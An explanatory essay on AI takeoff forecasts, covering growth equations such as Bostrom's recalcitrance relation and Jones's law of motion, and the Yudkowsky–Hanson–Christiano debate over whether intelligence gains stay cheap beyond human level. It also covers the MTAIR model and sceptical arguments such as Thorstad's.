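# How AI takeoff forecasts model the difficulty of improving intelligence near and beyond human level

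## What a takeoff forecast assumes about difficulty

AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Human-level AI, which some writers call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as a human professional. A takeoff forecast estimates how long the transition would take. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the chapter on this question in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), lists his three cases: a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days.

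A range that wide reflects disagreement about what happens once AI matches human researchers. The next gain in ability might then take a week or a decade. To pick a figure, a forecaster has to make assumptions about marginal difficulty, which is the research effort required for the next fixed gain in AI ability, and about how much research effort will be available.

### Why AI research can feed on itself

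Forecasters take a very short takeoff seriously because AI research is cognitive work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

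Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Ord uses the term broadly, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and even if the gains quickly fizzle out. This broad use is sensible because a loop can exist and hardly matter. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff search the web too, so the improvement speeds up their work on the next one. But if they spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

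AI could take over a far larger share of AI development. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI that reaches expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's existing computers could then support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

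How many AI researchers a developer can run depends on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If better software does the same work with half the computation, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. A developer can use an improved system for research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

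### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people, or the system itself, apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter, which is close to what marginal difficulty means here.

Bostrom expected optimization power to climb in two stages. Human-level AI would first attract interest and investment. Later the system would pass a "crossover" point, after which it would drive most of its own improvement, so the effort would grow with its ability. In his account, recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, depends on the route. Better public health and diet already give steeply diminishing returns as a way of raising human intelligence. For AI, recalcitrance could be very low. A system might be finished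 except for a single missing insight, it might read the whole internet in a short time, or its owners might buy more hardware.

*Superintelligence 6* describes the relation as true by definition, and it yields no forecast until someone specifies how optimization power and recalcitrance change. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) objected that Bostrom had given no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and worked through two cases to show how much depends on the missing detail. In both, the effort a system puts into improving itself grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence rises by a roughly constant amount each year. Benthall conceded that this is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion.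 The algebra does not show which case resembles AI research.

### The law of motion in later models

To get terms that they could hope to measure, later modellers turned to economics. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology, and most recent takeoff models start from it:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the level of the technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises.
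- L is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI.
- δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. A higher δ speeds everything up by the same factor.
- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its speed, because people working in parallel repeat one another's work.
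- β (beta) is the idea-difficulty parameter. The higher it is, the more quickly new improvements get harder to find as the technology advances.

The exponent 1−β is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of the technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With the same researchers, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. Equivalently, each doubling of A requires 2^β times as much research as the one before, after allowing for duplication. L^λ corresponds to optimization power in Bostrom's fraction, and A^β corresponds to recalcitrance.

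*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the growth-rate form to technology across the whole economy, with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4. With those values, doubling the technology level cuts the growth rate to about a fifth, and restoring the old rate takes roughly nine times as many researchers. β may be quite different for AI software, but there is good reason to think it is above zero, because nobody can make the same discovery twice. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) names two easy gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

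In Jones's model the researchers were people, and their numbers grew with the population. In takeoff models, AI supplies the research labour, L. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is the stock of compute and A is the efficiency of AI software, so every improvement in the software enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller, which is why forecasters often quote the ratio r = λ/β.

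This version has limitations that affect everything built on it. A measures software efficiency, and more efficient software supplies more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the outcome a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since developers could also work on making each system smarter. The equation also applies λ to any increase in researchers, however large. At λ = 3/4, a thousandfold increase would make progress about 178 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this extrapolation implausible, because extra researchers help only as long as the work can be split into useful tasks, done in parallel and recombined.

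*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a wider feedback loop, in which advances in one research field help research in others and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research plus 5% automation in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity within six years, meaning that growth becomes infinite at a finite date.

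### A worked example

Suppose that AI ability rises in steps, and that each step doubles the amount of research AI can do in a year, from 1 unit to 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the first step requires 1 unit of research, it takes one year. How long the later steps take depends on how quickly the research required for each step grows.

| Cost of each new step | Research required | Years taken | Total for five steps |
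|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 | just under 2 years |
| Doubles | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 years |
| Quadruples | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31 years |
| Rises super-exponentially | 1, 2, 16, 512, 65,536 | 1, 1, 4, 64, 4,096 | 4,166 years |

If each step takes twice as much research as the one before, the last step is sixteen times as hard as the first but takes exactly as long, because sixteen times as much research is available by then. Difficulty therefore matters only relative to how much each gain adds to research. Growth slows, in Tadepalli's words, when "each round of progress buys less than the next round costs".

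Saying that each step is "exponentially harder" does not settle whether progress speeds up or slows down. The effort required grows exponentially whether it rises by 50% or quadruples at each step. If research speed doubles at each step, a 50% rise gives steps of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32 years, so progress accelerates, while quadrupling slows it. Whether difficulty grows exponentially also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Progress also slows at a lower growth rate of difficulty when researchers duplicate work. If the AI workforce doubles at each step but λ is only 0.5, research speed rises by a factor of about 1.4, and effort requirements that double at each step give steps of 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 years.

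If every step took the same amount of work, even an endless series of steps would fit inside two years. Ord credits the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff with a similar model from 1985, in which AI researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, but such a curve can still describe a long stretch of growth before something outside the model interrupts it.

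In the law of motion, if there is no duplication and each step is a doubling of A, the research effort per step stays constant when β = 0, doubles from one step to the next when β = 1 and quadruples when β = 2. No fixed value of β gives the table's super-exponential row, so a forecaster who uses the equation with a constant β has ruled that row out before looking at any evidence.

### Four questions inside one word

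People who argue over whether intelligence is "hard" to improve may be arguing about any of several questions: how hard the next gain is at about the human level, how fast the difficulty grows beyond that level, whether there is a ceiling just above it, and whether progress is limited by intelligence or by something physical. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, poses roughly these questions.

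The difficulty of improving intelligence at the human level sets the starting pace of a takeoff. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers who had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably match a baby's at many times the expense. He wrote that a further "small percentage increase in cost" would then bring them to the baby Newton and better. A forecaster who thinks gains at the human level are harder than Good supposed makes every later step longer by the same factor, without yet assuming anything about how the steps compare with one another.

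That comparison depends on how fast difficulty grows, which can point to a different outcome than how hard gains are at the human level. Someone who saw only the early steps would draw the wrong conclusion in both of the following scenarios. Suppose first that gains are very hard at the human level but get no harder afterwards. If the first step takes ten years, the next four take 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 years, and any number of further steps fit within 20 years of the start. Now suppose that gains are easy at the human level but difficulty quadruples with each step. The first step takes about five weeks, and each later step takes twice as long as the one before. The second scenario is ahead for seven steps, which it completes in 12.7 years, compared with 19.8 in the first. It completes the eighth step after 25.5 years, by which time the first scenario has overtaken it and is close to vertical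 growth.

A ceiling is a level beyond which more research produces no further gains. Good judged it "odds on" that machines have no such ceiling. Under the law of motion, progress may become extremely slow but never stops, however large β is, so a modeller who believes in a ceiling has to add a term for it. Ord does this with a damping effect that starts out tiny and eventually cancels all growth. How much a ceiling matters depends on its height. If every step requires the same amount of research, a ceiling five steps up would still allow a 32-fold increase in research output within two years, whereas a ceiling one step up would leave AI not far from where it started.

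Physical processes can slow progress even where ideas are plentiful. Training runs, in which developers produce a new model from data, can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If no step can take less than three months, the constant-cost sequence becomes 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4 of a year. These five steps take 2.25 years in total, only slightly longer than the original 1.94. But because later steps no longer shrink, capability no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Instead, it doubles four times a year, or grows sixteenfold annually, for as long as costs stay constant.

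Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, but the simple form of the law of motion has no term for experiments. Using this equation assumes that a workforce of millions would never have to wait for compute. Tadepalli says that his own model, which counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, does not describe the conditions under which a lack of compute for experiments or training could prevent an explosion.

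## The case that gains stay cheap past the human level

For a takeoff, gains are cheap if each one adds more to an AI's research ability than to the difficulty of the next. The most detailed argument that this stays true well beyond the human level is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which predates the current generation of AI and draws on human evolution, the brain and the history of science. The paper continues his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to speed up growth gradually across the whole economy.

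### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks how much ability an AI gains by using the ability it already has to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and explains it with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and how long it takes to arrive.

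Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Ability grows only with the logarithm of effort, so an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.91 units, and reinvesting those raises the total gain only to 6.915.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. People have reinvested their discoveries for decades and the world economy has grown roughly exponentially, so AI simply joins in and raises the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
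- In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, because the AI can rewrite its own software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

He defended the explosion, though he granted that his reasoning yielded only qualitative predictions.

### What evolution shows about difficulty

Natural selection produced the human brain by the same blind process that produced the brains of other mammals. If each gain in intelligence had required far more selection than the one before, the later gains should have taken far longer. Yudkowsky saw no sign of such a slowdown. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans.

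Three fossils are weak evidence for a growth curve, since nobody knows how much intelligence increased between them. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and pointed to brain volumes, tools and campfires, which he thought showed steady or slightly accelerating progress. He also reasoned that if returns had fallen steeply, other species would have had time to nearly catch up with the leader. Instead, one species dominates the niche for intelligence, whereas many species are poisonous and none dominates the "poison niche".

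The argument is weaker if selection for intelligence became much stronger as humans evolved. Once early humans relied on intelligence to survive, competition among them probably depended more on it, and stronger selection could have hidden a rise in difficulty. Yudkowsky accepted this premise but used population genetics to limit how far difficulty could have risen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a whole population, and in a population of N it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen sharply as brains improved, evolution would have nearly stopped. This sets a minimum for the reproductive benefit of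 each mutation, but not for the gain in ability. Yudkowsky noted that the two can differ if, for instance, everyone competes to mate with whoever seems cleverest.

People can only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved, and this selection effect could hide how improbable some step toward it was. Yudkowsky relied on a result that such "hard steps", if they all succeed, should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history. The few million years between apes and humans are too short to fit that pattern. An improbable step may lie further back, but probably not in the period his argument uses.

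Applying the evolutionary record to AI assumes that the relative difficulty of the stages is similar for engineers and for evolution. Yudkowsky expected this to hold, though he thought engineers would find every stage easier because they can plan ahead. He would have been astonished if AI took eighty years to reach the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach ours. However, AI has not followed the evolutionary order. Language came very late in human evolution, but AI systems learned to handle it early, while they still lacked abilities that many animals have. Although the evolutionary record ends at the human level, Yudkowsky argued that there is no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply at exactly that point. An AI can also use each gain in intelligence to look for the next one, whereas evolution never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation.

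### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in 2018, which Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length and calls the changing selection pressures argument. Christiano pointed out that chimpanzees were never under much selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes to a chimpanzee might have greatly improved those abilities, but until late in the human lineage nothing favoured such changes. AI developers, by contrast, work on usefulness all the time, so they would pick up each gain as it became available, and usefulness would rise smoothly.

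This argument requires that simple changes were available in chimpanzees and that AI developers will not overlook similar ones. Ngo gave these claims rough probabilities of 50% and 30%, which would give a 15% chance that both hold if they were independent. He doubted that the changes were available, partly because culture may become useful quite abruptly. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill survives about ten copyings on average, and at 95% it survives about twenty. Small improvements in other abilities could therefore make culture far more valuable. Ngo also thought developers might overlook such changes, recalling that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to automatic training, which may miss a valuable ability just as evolution did.

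In 2021, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that small design changes can bring very broad gains. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest set of genetic changes turned a brain suited to making hand axes and outwitting rivals into one that could build nuclear plants.

Christiano's reply weakens the prediction of a sudden jump more than the claim that gains are easy to make. If selection for culture and technology began late and still produced humans within a few million years, those abilities were not very hard to improve once selection favoured them. Christiano also expected AI progress to accelerate enormously, but without a break in the trend.

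Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributed the human leap to the way evolution wastes learning. The animals of one generation perform billions of steps of learning between them, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, leaving only a slight shift in the population's genes. On this view, AI training does not have the waste that made the leap possible. Yudkowsky had considered a similar objection, that language and writing were a one-time gain with nothing comparable to follow. He replied that humans might be 1% of the way past that threshold rather than 99%, since they still cannot copy a complete skill from one head to another. Developers can copy a trained AI exactly, so at least one further gain of this kind is real, though the fossil record cannot show how much it adds to research.

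### Evidence from the brain

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and consume about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky concluded from the growth of brains during human evolution that better neural algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. If better algorithms had left little to gain from further thinking, brains should have shrunk, because a smaller brain could have done the same work with less energy. He also took the modest size of the increase as evidence against any theory in which each fixed gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware.

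There are two reasons for caution. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepted that the returns to brain size, or to intelligence itself, may have levelled off recently. AI developers have also relied on enormous increases in compute, so AI may need more resources to improve than biological intelligence did.

Yudkowsky has argued that the design of the brain must be fairly simple because the human genome is only about 750 megabytes. One objection is that a developing brain also absorbs a great deal of structure from its surroundings, which the genome does not have to contain. A short design can also be very hard to find. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that evolution went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it produced humans.

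Differences among people are more direct evidence about the human level. The mathematician John von Neumann had the same basic brain design as everyone else, and his brain was not visibly much larger than average, yet he accomplished far more than most scientists. Across the population, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3. Some drugs, and even a change of mood, can improve a person's thinking. If the brain were already at an optimum, such crude interventions would almost always make thinking worse.

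All this suggests that minds better than ours could have designs only slightly different from ours, but it does not show how to build them. In Yudkowsky's own fizzle scenario, people try to reproduce exceptional intelligence and fail, or find that it costs more than it is worth.

### The limits of human science

Yudkowsky thought an AI could compete with human civilization using far less computing power than all human brains combined. Seven billion people, with 10^11 neurons each, a thousand synapses per neuron and about 100 signals a second, perform roughly 10^26 operations per second, but he argued that very little of this goes into research. Most people are not scientists, and scientists spend years in school learning what others already know, sleep every night, and exchange ideas through slow speech and writing. He cited Garry Kasparov's chess game against "The World", in which Kasparov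 beat a large crowd that pooled its suggestions. He later added that Kasparov had been able to read the crowd's online discussion, which weakens the example.

Yudkowsky also thought science gained remarkably little from additional scientists. Their numbers grew vastly, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. One explanation is that problems get harder, which corresponds to a high β in the law of motion. Another is that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries, so many extra scientists have little to do, which corresponds to a low λ. Yudkowsky acknowledged that either would hold back AI researchers too, but he preferred to blame human institutions and habits, such as bureaucracy, poor funding decisions and established scientists who will not change their minds.

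He had little evidence for preferring the institutional explanation, and he conceded that the sociology of science was not his field. If institutions caused the slowdown, AI could escape most of it, but if the problems themselves caused it, the same history is evidence that gains become harder to achieve. Some of AI's advantage may also come too early to matter for takeoff. AI systems avoid the limits of human communication well before they reach the human level, so their ability at that point may already include the benefit.

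### Hanson's accumulated parts

Hanson doubted that a few insights into the architecture of minds could carry an AI far. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even this "nowhere near enough". He expected useful intelligence to consist of a great many parts that numerous projects would build, improve and trade, as firms do in an economy. He proposed using citations to test whether machine learning advances in leaps. If it does, a few breakthrough papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. If citations are no more concentrated than in other fields, progress probably consists of many small contributions. The test cannot rule out a decisive insight that nobody has found yet.

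Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, because a capable system also needs a lot of good content. He was right that content matters but wrong that people would have to assemble it part by part. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could write a working app from a short prompt although nobody had programmed it with any representation of app-writing. It got that content from its training data.

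Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's economic forecasts counted only more minds of human quality and left out better minds. He argued that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean he thinks it negligible.

Takeoff could be fast even if intelligence consists of many small parts. No single discovery would then cause a sudden jump, but millions of AI researchers could work on the parts at the same time.

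### How wide the human range is

People usually picture intelligence as running from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky preferred a scale that starts with a rock and passes through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees. On that scale all humans are close together, and an AI that improves steadily would quickly go from the level of the least able person to that of the most able. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this expectation with the record of game-playing programs, which took decades to cross the human range. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has compiled several such histories.

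| Task | Range that AI crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained human | 3 years (2012–2015) |

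AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) tracks the progress of chess programs by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. A program reached a beginner's rating of about 800 by 1957, though the sources for that date are poor. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any human has achieved, and by July 2020 the best program stood at 3558. Programs gained about 43 points a year within the human range and about 47 a year beyond it, so progress did not slow past the human level. But the programs also ran on ever faster computers, so steady gains in rating do not mean that each gain took the same resources.

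How long Go programs took to cross the human range depends on the starting point. They went from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion Lee Sedol in about six months. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, measures from beginner level, which programs had passed by 1987, to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player.

AI crossed the human range quickly in image recognition partly because the upper bar was lower than in chess. The task was to name the object in a photograph within five guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) set the lower bar at a 19% error rate, the median for five people who tried the task without training. It set the upper bar at 5.1%, the error rate of one trained annotator. One AI system beat the lower bar in 2012, with 15.3% errors,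 and another beat the upper bar in 2015, with 4.5%. Nobody spends a lifetime competing at this task as people do at chess, so the best possible human score may be much higher than the annotator's.

If AI crosses the range of human research ability as fast as it did in image recognition, systems that can replace an average researcher will soon outperform the best, as we would expect if gains are easy at the human level. If the crossing is as slow as in chess, where it took 49 years, there will be a long period in which AI is better than some researchers and worse than others. Even then takeoff could be quick, because human programmers did the work that improved chess programs over those 49 years. If AI made research fifty times as fast, the same work could take about a year. A wide human range is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump from below average to better than the best humans,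 but much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion that starts while AI is still within that range.

### How the MTAIR project turned analogies into a forecast

These analogies are suggestive but not decisive, so forecasters mostly weigh them by intuition. In 2021 and 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project tried to make the weighing explicit. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes software that models the main disagreements about AI risk and lets users enter their own probabilities. The project extended a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

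The part of the model that concerns difficulty has five areas of analogy:

- human biological evolution
- human culture and history
- the human brain
- machine learning, including what systems such as GPT-3 imply
- the longer history of AI, especially the "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge

A user also enters general beliefs about intelligence, such as whether it makes sense to rank minds on a single scale. The AI researcher François Chollet denies that it does.

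These inputs determine the model's answers to the project's four questions, which are how difficult gains are at the human level, how that difficulty grows beyond it, whether there is a nearby ceiling, and whether external factors such as slow experiments limit progress. In the model, gains are "strongly increasingly difficult" if their difficulty grows exponentially or faster, which the project treats as enough to prevent an intelligence explosion through software. This definition is too broad, because progress still accelerates if research speed grows faster than difficulty.

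For the two questions about difficulty, the project combines the analogies with a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, the user estimates how probable it would be in a world where gains are easy and in a world where they are hard. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that a forecaster starts with even odds and accepts two claims in favour of easy gains, with likelihood ratios of 2 and 1.5:

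odds of easy gains = 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75%.

This method treats whether a claim is true and whether it bears on AI as separate questions. Neuroscientists may learn whether the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has a uniform structure and still not know what follows for machines. Suppose the neocortex has a 60% chance of being uniform if gains are easy and a 30% chance if they are hard. A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that gains are easy should move to 67% on learning that the neocortex is uniform, and to 36% on learning that it is not. A forecaster who is only 70% confident that it is uniform should weight those two figures accordingly, which gives 58%.

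The classifier is "naive" because it assumes that the claims are independent once we know whether gains are easy or hard. MTAIR's analogies overlap, because the quick evolution of the human brain, the small genome and the differences among people all concern how much a small change to a primate brain can achieve. If the claim with a ratio of 1.5 only restates the other, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, not 75%. If it adds a little, say a factor of 1.1, the result is 69%. The error grows with the number of claims. Five independent claims with a ratio of 2 each would give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%, but five versions of the same fact would give only 67%.

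### From difficulty to takeoff speed

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* explains how the estimates feed three further parts of the model. One concerns discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability at about the human level without self-improvement. If gains are difficult there, AI probably still needs many breakthroughs, and the last will add only a little. If AI needs only a few, which the project provisionally defines as at most two new paradigms and nine lesser breakthroughs, the last could add a great deal. A jump could also come from adding a missing component that makes everything else work. For example, a simulation of a human brain that is 99% complete would presumably have far less than 99% of a person's abilities.

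In the model, an intelligence explosion can happen through software only if gains do not become sharply harder to make, there is no ceiling just above the human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence. The model also allows an explosion through hardware, in which AI designs better chips that let more AIs run.

Takeoff speed here means how fast the world economy grows. In an explosion, the economy's doubling time keeps shrinking until growth reaches physical limits. Without one, growth settles at a new exponential rate. The project first estimates that rate from the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which on their own suggest a doubling time of days to weeks, and then adjusts the estimate for the difficulty of further gains.

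The project summarized the main positions as follows:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity without self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Accelerates with no significant intermediate doublings | Accelerates, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles over years or longer |

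Yudkowsky and Christiano thus both expected an explosion but disagreed about what would lead up to it. Christiano was far from certain of his view, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

The model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity, and the project acknowledged that this can mislead. In its example, a language model improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a test, exactly as the trend predicts. The weaker version can do little more than write news articles, while the stronger one can plan a year ahead and run a company, which is a very large discontinuity in economic usefulness.

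## The case that gains become steeply harder or hit a ceiling

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion argue from different premises and predict anything from slower growth to a complete halt. In most of their arguments, intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises. In the law of motion, however, progress slows only if difficulty rises faster than AI's research capacity, so that β exceeds λ.

### Easy ideas come first

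The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish live in shallow water and bite readily, so catching one takes minutes. The rest are warier and live deeper, so catching one eventually takes days or weeks. He argues that researchers likewise make the easy discoveries first and need more effort for each later one.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research yields, was falling in a wide range of industries. In semiconductors it fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers had to spend vastly more on research to keep doubling the capacity of their chips every two years. Thorstad adds examples from medicine and farming. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars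 of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad's argument depends on the premise that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so AI researchers will face it too. He grants that AI could escape one cause of falling productivity, which is that human scientists must learn more and more before they can contribute. The premise is convincing, but it shows only that difficulty rises. Thorstad warns that even a slow rise would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the AI workforce would also grow with every round.

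The chip figures show how much faster the research workforce could grow than the difficulty of research. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research required for each doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, or only about 14% per doubling. If the researchers had been AIs running on the chips, and their number had doubled whenever capacity did, then after twenty doublings the research would have been about 15 times as hard and the workforce about a million times as large. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since chip makers also need new factories and AI software may get harder to improve much faster than chips did. But it shows that progress could accelerate even if research productivity fell by a very large amount.

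Thorstad also places the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, because their predictions require extraordinary growth to last. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad compares such models with a 1960 model of world population, which extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

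The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that growth would last because any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person allowed the computing pioneer Alan Turing to invent a computer, while the average person would invent nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

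Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely on present evidence, though not physically impossible. His arguments are strongest against predictions that AI will become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people, the kind of explosion he set out to assess. They are much weaker against an acceleration that ends after two or three doublings.

### Successors that take longer and add less

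According to the hard intelligence hypothesis, an AI's intelligence grows less than proportionally to the resources used to raise it, including the AI's own intelligence. Each successor would take longer to build than the last and would be a smaller improvement. AI would therefore take longer to go from human level to far beyond it than it took to reach human level from just below.

The hypothesis alone does not imply these predictions. Suppose every generation of AI takes the same time to build and adds the square root of its predecessor's intelligence. Starting from 100, intelligence rises by 10.0, then 10.5, then 11.0 points. The returns are less than proportional, and percentage growth falls from 10% to 9.1%, yet each successor adds more than the one before. For the gains to shrink, the problem has to get harder faster than the AI gets better at solving it. The prediction about time also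 requires difficulty to rise quickly. If one successor takes a month to build and the next takes six, even though the AI doing the work is twice as productive, the second must require twelve times as much research as the first.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives a milder example, in which an AI improves at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. An AI with an intelligence of 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one at 1,000, and growth would be barely faster than linear. Its author, who has studied the mathematics of computational difficulty, finds it very plausible that returns in machine design diminish as they do in chess, but concedes that nobody can be sure. This is enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

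Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues as evidence of weak returns. In all five areas it covers (chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reserves), computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

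This evidence is indirect. The ratings for chess and Go are logarithmic, so linear growth in them partly reflects the choice of scale. A forecaster also has to know how much gains in performance speed up AI research, which none of the five tasks measures.

Friction could slow AI progress even if good ideas remain plentiful. *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post in the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that AI models would become central to AI development, but that losses and repetition would grow as developers added compute and AI agents, making progress closer to linear than exponential. In the law of motion, this is mainly a claim that λ is low, meaning that a much larger AI workforce would not speed up progress much.

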